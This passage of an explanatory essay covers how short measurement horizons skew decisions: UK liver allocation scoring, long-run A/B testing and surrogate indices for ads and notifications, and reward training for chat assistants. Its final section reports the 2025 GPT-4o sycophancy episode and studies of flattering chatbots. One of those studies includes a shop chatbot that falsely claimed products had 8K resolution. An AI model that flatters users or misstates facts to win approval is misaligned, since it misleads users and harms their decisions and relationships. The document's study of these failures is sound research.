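Doubling the horizon to ten years doesn't change the order of the two patients or the size of the older patient's lead. Both would still be alive ten years after a transplant, so they differ only in how soon they would die without one. The order changes only when the horizon passes 14.3 years. In real groups, some older recipients die within ten years, so the change would probably come sooner. A committee that extended the horizon only as far as its data allowed could still find that the ranking barely moved.

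A longer horizon does not help every younger patient. If the 35-year-old could live for 25 years without a transplant, a transplant would add only 5 years over their lifetime, and the 65-year-old would come first under any of these horizons.

### Why the score mostly measures urgency

About 85% of patients live for at least five years after a transplant. If the other 15% died at an even rate over that period, the average survival within the five years would be

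$$0.85 \times 5 + 0.15 \times 2.5 \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

Narayanan and colleagues put the actual figure at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Because of the cap, a group that goes on to live for 12 years gets about the same number as a group that goes on to live for 30. The main remaining difference between patients is how soon they would die without a transplant.

The medians from the Edinburgh patients show the same thing. The two age groups differ by 624 days, of which 598 come from predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from predicted survival with one. Predicted survival after the operation therefore has very little influence on the ranking, although NHSBT replaced the old system mainly to take account of it.

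The cap explains only part of the age gap. It removes younger patients' main advantage, but it doesn't explain why the formula predicts that they will live so much longer without a transplant than older patients whose disease is equally severe. Much of that difference probably comes from how the waiting-list model uses age.

The model may be partly right. Attia and colleagues report that death rates became equal across the age range after the scheme began, which suggests that older patients had been at a disadvantage. But survival without a transplant is difficult to estimate from a waiting list. Doctors tend to transplant the sickest patients, so nobody finds out how long those patients would have lived otherwise. A model that drops them from the data once they receive a transplant will overestimate how long other patients would survive without one.

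NHSBT tried to correct for this in the original model by giving extra weight to patients who stayed on the list despite a high chance of a transplant. Prosepe and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, which takes the patients on the list at each of a series of dates and reweights them by their chances of receiving a liver. It also allows for differences in the quality of donor livers. In simulations, it estimated benefit better than simpler methods. It would improve predictions within whatever horizon a designer chose, but the designer would still have to decide how long that horizon should be.

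### The separate error for cancer patients

The score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer, for a different reason. The waiting-list model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without it. This made the benefit of a transplant look small, and cancer patients rarely received livers through the score during the first three years.

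NHSBT had fitted separate models for patients with cancer and other patients. The original cancer model was based on only 660 registrations, against 3,859 for the other patients, and had very little information beyond two years. Because the models were separate, the problem showed up only when researchers ran the same simulated patients through both.

In 2018–19, cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list but received 12% of the transplants. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the results paper that accompanied the 2021 methods paper of the same title, tested 14 versions of the score on 1,194 registrations from 2018–19. The version the working group recommended raised cancer patients' share of transplants to 15%. It led to an estimated 48 deaths or removals from the list because of worsening illness, compared with 49 under the existing score and 61 in reality. NHSBT updated the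 score in October 2022.

The cancer error was a mistake in prediction, so a model that predicted five-year survival perfectly would not have made it. That model would still rank the 65-year-old above the 35-year-old in the example, because the objective counts only the first five years of benefit.

Correcting the cancer error was likely to make things worse for younger patients. In the recommended version, people aged 17 to 49 received 131 of 556 livers, compared with 156 of 559 in reality, while the number going to people aged 60 or over rose from 213 to 252. NHSBT noted the shift and explained that cancer patients tend to be older, but did not treat this as a reason to reconsider the cap.

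### How the age gap became public

According to Narayanan and colleagues, a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023 brought the issue to a wider audience. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that the score existed. Officials repeatedly told her that the explanation would be too hard to understand. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal. Meredith eventually found an online calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and colleagues, that let her see how the results depended on age.

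Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHSBT rejected similar claims about people under 40. A spokesperson said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they came top of the ranking, and another 285 by other routes.

These figures show that younger adults could rank high, although about two thirds of the recipients in that age group did not get their livers through the score. Judging whether younger adults had a fair chance would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

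In NHSBT's data for 2018–19, 51% of registered patients aged 17 to 29 received one of the livers in its analysis, compared with about 38% of those in their thirties and forties and 55% of those in their sixties. So the youngest adults did fairly well that year, but patients aged 30 to 49 did worse than those in their fifties and sixties. The lowest share, 33%, was among patients aged 70 or over, but there were only 15 of them. The counts don't separate patients who came top of the ranking from those who received a liver after others had declined it, and they predate the 2022 update.

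### The case for the score

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, that patients lived longer after joining the list, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. These benefits are substantial and were among the scheme's original aims.

Later results are less consistent. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, when several centres closed temporarily.

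It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the score. National sharing of livers began at the same time, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that it helped very ill patients in regions that had previously had too few livers. Allen and colleagues tested the score separately in simulations, comparing it with ranking patients only by survival on the list or only by survival after a transplant. The combined score led to the fewest deaths and the most years of life.

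All the monitoring figures cover only the first few years, so none of them would change if every liver went to someone who would live for 30 more years instead of 12. Attia and colleagues make a related point when they call for measures beyond deaths on the waiting list.

Since 2006, the countries in the Eurotransplant organ-sharing network have ranked patients by the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), which uses three blood tests to estimate how soon someone will die without a transplant. Attia and colleagues found that neither the Eurotransplant system nor the American one gave priority by age. But as Prosepe and colleagues point out, MELD leaves out survival after the operation, so it counts even less of a transplant's benefit than the UK score does. A reader who replied to Narayanan and colleagues also cited a letter in *The Lancet* about MELD's problems with cancer patients.

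Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age gap while keeping a benefit score. NHSBT could collect longer-term data, or it could choose a target age distribution for recipients and maximise benefit within it. It could also remove age from the inputs, which they think would be easier to defend in public but a worse solution, because removing sensitive inputs often fails to remove the bias.

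### The opposite dispute over kidneys in the United States

Counting benefit over a whole lifetime would address the younger patients' complaint but give older patients a reason to complain. This problem arose in the United States in the 2000s, when the committee responsible for national kidney rules considered ranking people by "life years from transplant", the difference between a patient's predicted lifetime with a new kidney and on dialysis. Younger patients usually had more years to gain, so the proposal would have given fewer kidneys to older patients.

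Critics objected that this was age discrimination, and the committee abandoned the idea. The rules that took effect in December 2014 make more limited use of predicted survival. The fifth of patients with the longest predicted survival after a transplant get priority for the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest. For most other kidneys, waiting time matters much more. Narayanan and colleagues recommend *Voices in the Code*, a book about how the new rules were developed. They note that public participation improved the system, but the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

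The two disputes show that better data would not settle which horizon to use. Even with perfect predictions, people could disagree about whether a 35-year-old should go ahead of a 65-year-old because of the extra years of life. A five-year cap and a lifetime horizon lead to opposite answers, and NHSBT chose the cap because of the length of its records.

### The 2025 review and the current rules

NHSBT formally reviewed the scheme in 2025. In April, the seven patient groups asked it to consider giving more weight to years gained beyond the cap, since longer-term data now existed. They also wanted it to count quality of life on the waiting list, which the score does not include. One patient, who waited more than three years before receiving a liver at 39, was too ill to work by the second year.

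PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to a draft of the review dated 29 September 2025. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. According to the charity, the draft proposed a simpler score that ranks patients by need, using clinical factors beyond UKELD and possibly quality of life. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients disadvantaged by the score because of their diagnosis could receive extra points, everyone could appeal, and a public calculator would show people their scores.

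These changes would address much of the unfairness that younger patients complained of, but a needs-based score would still not count the years after the first five. Two equally ill patients aged 35 and 65 would rank roughly equally, even if the younger stood to gain 27 years and the older 11. The scheme would, in effect, stop ranking people by how much longer a transplant would let them live. That may well be the right decision, given how little the survival half of the formula contributed and how the American proposal fared. But it would change the scheme's purpose, since NHSBT introduced the score partly to gain more years of life from each liver.

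Putting the changes into practice may take time. PSC Support complained that NHSBT had left earlier agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. In the December issue of NHSBT's *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe also co-wrote the Attia study.

The version of the allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which includes age as one of its inputs. In November 2026, NHSBT's *Policies and guidance* page still listed that policy for allocating livers, but without giving a version number.

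## Search advertising and notifications: short experiments and changing users

The five-year cap in the liver score came from the length of NHSBT's records. Online companies often have a horizon of about two weeks, because that is how long they test a change before deciding whether to keep it. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to one random group of users and the existing version to another, then compares the groups on a metric such as clicks, visits or revenue.

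*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, which typically last between three days and three months. All the participants agreed that companies care most about results over a quarter or a year. Companies can't wait that long for each decision, so they extrapolate from short experiments.

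Companies use decision rules to choose which tested versions of a product to launch. As Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a company might launch whichever version does best on its main metric, require a statistically significant gain, or reject any version that makes the app crash more often. A company that applies such a rule thousands of times a year is optimising its product, with the metric as the objective. Each accepted change raises the score at two weeks, regardless of its effect at six months.

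Randomisation makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but users still take time to adapt. People who have found search ads useful for years will probably keep clicking for a while after the ads get worse.

### How a revenue gain can turn into a loss

A search engine's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows, times the clicks per ad, times the price per click. (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break revenue down in a similar way, starting from the number of visits.)

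Suppose a search engine shows 1,000 ads per 1,000 searches. Users click on 5% of them, and each click earns $0.50, so the revenue is $25. The company then increases the number of ads to 1,100. The extra ads are slightly less relevant, so clicks per ad immediately drop to 4.8%. Users also gradually learn to ignore ads, which eventually reduces clicks per ad by a further 10%. After $t$ days, this learned reduction is $10\% \times (1 - e^{-t/60})$.

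| Time since the change | Clicks per ad | Revenue per 1,000 searches | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.00% | $25.00 | |
| First day | 4.80% | $26.40 | +5.6% |
| Day 14 | 4.70% | $25.85 | +3.4% |
| Day 45 | 4.55% | $25.01 | About 0 |
| Day 90 | 4.43% | $24.35 | −2.6% |
| Eventually | 4.32% | $23.76 | −5.0% |

A two-week test would show a gain every day, so the company would launch the change. Revenue falls below its old level in the seventh week, and by about day 106 the losses have cancelled out the early gains.

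### How Google measured ads blindness

Three Google researchers, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), studied this kind of learning in *Focusing on the Long-term*. They use "ads blindness" for users becoming less inclined to click on ads and "ads sightedness" for users becoming more inclined to. Their 2015 blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explains how they measured these changes.

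Measuring how users learn required running an A/B test for longer, but that alone was not enough. The immediate effect of showing different ads is usually much larger than the effect of learning, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even a small variation in this effect could hide the learning, and the researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistical models.

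Instead, the researchers added a "post-period", in which Google gave both groups the same treatment again after months of showing them different ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from their earlier experience. In the invented example, if the company went back to 1,000 ads after 90 days, the group that had seen more ads would click on about 4.6% of them and the other group on 5%. The researchers also compared the groups under identical treatment before the experiment, to check that they started out alike.

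A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, which can take months. To follow learning as it happened, the researchers added a second experiment. Google tells browsers apart by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Each day, the second experiment showed the changed ads to a new random sample of cookies from a large pool that nearly always received the existing version. These newcomers saw the same ads that day as the long-term treatment group, so a difference in clicking reflected what each group had seen before. On day 90 of the invented example, newcomers would click on 4.80% of ads and the long-term group on 4.43%.

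The researchers plotted results for ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Adding ads can therefore cause blindness by lowering average quality, while better ads can make people click more.

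Users whose cookies last for months may be unusual, which could bias the results. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this would not explain why ad quality predicted the results so reliably, and they also ran other checks for bias. Their method still doesn't capture how advertisers respond, because the experiments randomise users. Clicks per ad also leaves out people who stop using the search engine, since they no longer see any ads.

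### Rewriting the launch criterion

Google could not run a study of about three months for every proposed change. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore built a model that uses measures of ad quality available in a short test to predict how much users will learn to click or ignore ads. Google included these predictions in its criterion for judging experiments, so that the criterion covered long-run effects as well as immediate revenue.

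In the invented example, a correct model would predict from the first days that clicks per ad will eventually fall by 10%. The company would combine this with the immediate 5.6% gain in revenue:

$$1.056 \times 0.90 \approx 0.95$$

The new criterion shows a 5% loss, so the company would reject a change that it would have launched under the old one.

The researchers had very little data for building the model because each long study gave only one data point. They chose simple, interpretable models, partly because a complicated model can fit a handful of studies well and still predict the next one badly. Changes to the page's design were much harder to model than changes to the ads.

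In 2011, Google changed its formula for choosing and ordering ads to give more weight to whether users are satisfied after they click. Later studies found strong learning effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on mobile search by about 50% over two years. In their blog post, the researchers report that the cut was good for both users and the business. They write that the idea that more ads mean more money is misguided in the long run, even though short tests might support it.

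The new criterion accounts for long-run effects, but it counts users' annoyance only if the annoyance changes what they do. At Google, happier users also clicked more, so the company had a commercial reason to show fewer ads, which other companies may not have. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a "holdout" group of Facebook users who saw no ads in their feeds. The company kept them out of its experiments so that it could measure the combined effect of many changes. According to the *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a nine-year comparison between this group and users who saw ads found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook.

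Three months may also be too short for some services. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

### Fewer notifications on Facebook

In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, published the results of an experiment on notifications that had run for more than a year. Facebook sent one group of users only relevant notifications. At first they spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more. Sigerson and colleagues report the direction of both effects but not their size.

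The early loss is easy to explain, because even notifications that aren't very interesting often prompt a visit. The later gain may have come from people taking notifications more seriously once most were worth opening. Facebook would have dropped the change if it had judged it by time spent in the first two weeks.

Meta found a different problem with notifications on Instagram. A model chose who would receive a daily digest by predicting who would click on it (Meta, 2022). Click rates rose, but many of the digests went to active users who would have seen the same posts anyway, because the model did not estimate whether a notification would change a user's behaviour. When engineers replaced it with a model that estimated this effect, Instagram sent far fewer notifications with no fall in engagement.

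A related experiment used reinforcement learning to account for later effects when deciding whether to send each notification. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports that the best version sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and the number of daily users rose.

Sigerson and colleagues describe two other experiments in which the early and late results pointed in opposite directions.

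| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

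In all three experiments, the lower-quality version did better at first. But early gains in engagement don't always reverse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes experiments in which platforms gave some users a feed ordered mainly by time. These users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it than users with the usual ranking, and the difference lasted for months or years.

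### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Google's model is a surrogate, an early measurement used to estimate a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) sets out a general method from economics for combining several such measurements.

The method begins with past records that include both early and late outcomes. Researchers use these to fit a model that predicts the late outcome $Y$ from the early outcomes $S$ and background facts about each person $X$. The prediction is the surrogate index:

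$$h(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S,X]$$

In a new experiment, the researchers wait only for the early outcomes, calculate the index for each participant, and estimate the long-run effect as the difference between the two groups' average index values.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Nothing unmeasured may influence both who gets the treatment and how they do, which randomisation takes care of. The relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, an assumption called comparability. The most demanding assumption is surrogacy. Once researchers know a person's early outcomes and background, knowing which group the person was in must not improve their prediction of the late outcome. In symbols, where $A$ is the group,

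$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose long-run results were already known. A summary of *The Surrogate Index* by Chetty, Athey and colleagues (2019) reports that employment rates in the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data. This saves a lot of time, but the result comes from one programme, and the early employment rates were part of the nine-year average.

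### How a surrogate can point the wrong way

Permanent changes to a product tend to violate surrogacy because they keep affecting users after the early measurements stop. In the search example, the treatment group brings in more revenue on day 14, so an index that uses only revenue and clicks up to that day would probably predict higher revenue on day 90 too. The index includes nothing that predicts what users will learn after day 14, whereas Google's model included ad quality, which does.

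The early and late outcomes may also share a cause. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, show how this can make a surrogate index overestimate long-run effects. For example, people with more free time may visit a website more often and also keep using it for longer. If a company persuades busy people to visit more often, they still have no more free time, so they may not keep using the site for as long as the index predicts.

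Suppose a company's records show that users who visit one more day a week are 10 percentage points more likely to be active a year later. Extra notifications raise visits by 0.2 days a week, so the index predicts a gain of 2 points. If free time accounts for half of that difference, the extra visits add only 1 point. If the notifications also annoy some people into leaving, and this lowers the activity rate by 3 points, the net effect is a loss of 2 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, where a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome it stands for.

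A surrogate index can also make such a mistaken estimate look more certain than it is. Sigerson and colleagues note that estimates from an index often have much narrower margins of error than direct measurements of the late outcome. These margins account for chance variation but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

### How often surrogates agree with long-run results

The most detailed published comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 past tests of personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 changed versions. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days. The predicted and actual effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

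About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The surrogate predicted no effect in about 86.5% of cases, so it must have differed from the 63-day result in at least 7.5% of them. The true rate of agreement therefore seems to be at most 92.5%.

Of the versions that Netflix would have launched on the surrogate's evidence, 79% also had a significant benefit over 63 days, and none of the rest did significant harm. But Netflix would have found only 65% of the versions that were beneficial over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed ones by running about 53% more tests, which is feasible because two-week tests free up so much capacity.

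This is good evidence for using surrogates over two months, but it is little evidence about effects that take a year to appear, as they did in the notifications experiment. The 63-day outcome was also an average that included the first 14 days, so the surrogate already covered 22% of the period it was used to predict.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) tested a surrogate over 18 months in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*. After the first month, its estimates of a treatment's effect on revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to treat using only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice, so how a company combines early measurements can matter a lot.

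More recent work tries to learn from collections of past experiments. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company, and found that the data violated both surrogacy and comparability. They predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 using earlier experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days. This method made substantially smaller errors than simplified versions of the surrogate index that use only group averages. They do not report how often the predictions would have led to the right decision.

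Chou and colleagues compared decision rules instead, by estimating how much each would have improved Netflix's main business metric across 123 past tests. A version can win a test partly by luck, which exaggerates its benefit. To avoid this, they chose each test's winner using data from some participants and measured its effect on the others. One new rule raised the estimated total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

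Most experts at the 2026 workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They made exceptions for changes to content quality, for pricing, and for games that push players too hard to spend money. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric. The size of an effect is more likely to change over time than its sign. On social media, participants said, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve, a two-week test would measure only about 28% of the eventual effect.

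Reversals may be more common than the experts think, because companies don't choose at random which experiments to run for a long time. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams usually stop a test early when the results look very bad. This makes it especially hard to discover changes that start badly and turn out well, like Facebook's notifications. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments, since a company has no other way to check whether its surrogate works.

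A surrogate that worked in the past can also fail once a team starts optimising it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform whose past experiments show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If the team then sends every user a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise but may no longer predict day-60 engagement.

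## Chat assistants: training on ratings of single answers

Developers train chat assistants partly on ratings that people give just after reading one answer. Unlike a two-week experiment, these ratings don't record what people do afterward. They reflect how helpful the answer seems, and can't account for whether the user later regrets acting on it or how a year of similar answers affects them.

### How ratings become a reward

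Developers fit the reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLHS*. When a rater has preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for a prompt $x$, training adjusts the scores $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$ to reduce the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

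Suppose a user has quarrelled with their manager and wants help resigning by text message tonight. One answer praises the user's courage and drafts the message, while another suggests waiting until morning. Raters compare the two answers without finding out whether the user still wanted to resign the next day. If 70 of 100 prefer the encouraging answer, the loss is lowest when that answer scores $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ points higher. The assistant then becomes more likely to encourage people in similar situations.

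Developers can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. These users have an advantage over hired raters because they are asking about their own problems. However, only some users choose to rate answers, and they usually do so before they have acted on the advice.

Ratings also leave out effects on other people. The manager in the example doesn't rate the answer, and the score doesn't measure how closely the answer resembles those other users received.

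Liang and colleagues point out that an answer influences even a careful rater's prediction of its consequences. If the answer makes a bad plan sound promising, a rater who now expects the plan to work will give it a good rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users with unwarranted agreement "sycophancy".

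OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more technical detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

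A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

$$(1-w) \times 1 - w \times 2 = 1 - 3w$$

With $w = 0.2$, the candid answer still scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one. If another change raises $w$ to 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. A team that tested each change separately could find nothing wrong and still release a model that flatters users.

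OpenAI's reports do not include the real weights or results from removing one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. Researchers at OpenAI were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

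In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. That evidence was much like the new reward signal, so the test was poorly suited to finding what the signal left out.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

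The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company probably found the problem quickly because the flattery was obvious. If an update had instead made users slightly less willing to apologise to their friends, the company would have seen nothing unusual in two days of monitoring.

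OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. In its earlier report, it had promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

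Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but did not name a measure or give results. It also said that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and planned to have ChatGPT help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, instead of answering for them.

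In the same post, OpenAI says it tracks whether users return each day, week or month, because returning suggests that they find ChatGPT useful. This measure covers a longer period than a rating of one answer, but people may also return to an assistant because it flatters them. In an article on education, OpenAI recognises a related measurement problem, which is that short-term recall may improve while persistence or motivation declines.

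### Four weeks of daily use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

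At the end, participants were very slightly less lonely than at the start, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started with similar scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so some might have used the chatbot more because a bad month had made them lonelier.

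Among people who chatted for the same time each day, users of the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. But voice users also chatted longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and people who chatted longer tended to be more dependent. If voice leads people to chat longer, it may increase dependence in a way that a comparison at equal times leaves out.

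The trial is useful evidence about four weeks of chatbot use. But it did not compare models with different training, so it can't show how much of any effect comes from training on ratings.

### Flattering advice and the other person in a quarrel

Experiments on sycophancy come closer to that question because they vary the behaviour that ratings appear to encourage. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

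The researchers then ran three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read an answer that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, participants spent eight turns talking with a flattering or a critical chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
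|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like answers | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with answers labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received flattering answers with people who received critical ones. Neither the tone of the answer nor its label made a significant difference to these two outcomes. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering answers.

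Participants also rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to want to use the flattering model again. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore train the assistant to make reconciliation less likely, and training it to increase the number of returning users would probably encourage the same behaviour.

Participants reported these intentions right after a single conversation. The comparison was between affirmation and disapproval, because participants often took a "neutral" answer as agreement, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproval rather than the affirmation.

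A longer trial addressed both limits. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or were in a group without a chatbot. For the neutral version, the researchers ran each answer through the model again to remove validating language.

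At the end, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They did not spend less time with others, but they seem to have compared them with the chatbot differently. Participants with the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering version, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

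The flattering version also brought people closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, and general emotional well-being did not differ between the chatbot groups. These effects are small, even though the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery was likely to matter most. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could still add up across hundreds of millions of users, but three weeks is too short to tell whether they grow, level off or fade.

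In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chat assistant, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering version. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to base their choice on useful advice. Because more than half preferred the flattering version to both alternatives, a reward model fitted to these choices would score it highest.

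### Rating an answer after seeing the consequences

Liang and colleagues propose delaying the rating until the rater knows what happened next. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so they use a language model to simulate the consequences. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

Their main test is an online shop. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. Training works as follows:

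1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, talks to the chatbot and buys one of the products or nothing.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, which includes whether the product meets the requirement.
3. A simulated rater compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
4. Developers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons by standard methods.

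For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on ratings given before the outcome was known. They also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,500 and a customer who needs 8K pays $1,800 for another one, the score is 0.83.

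One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' real outcome averaged −0.71, which was worse than if they had left the shop. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, average satisfaction fell to 0.41, but the real outcome rose to 0.18.

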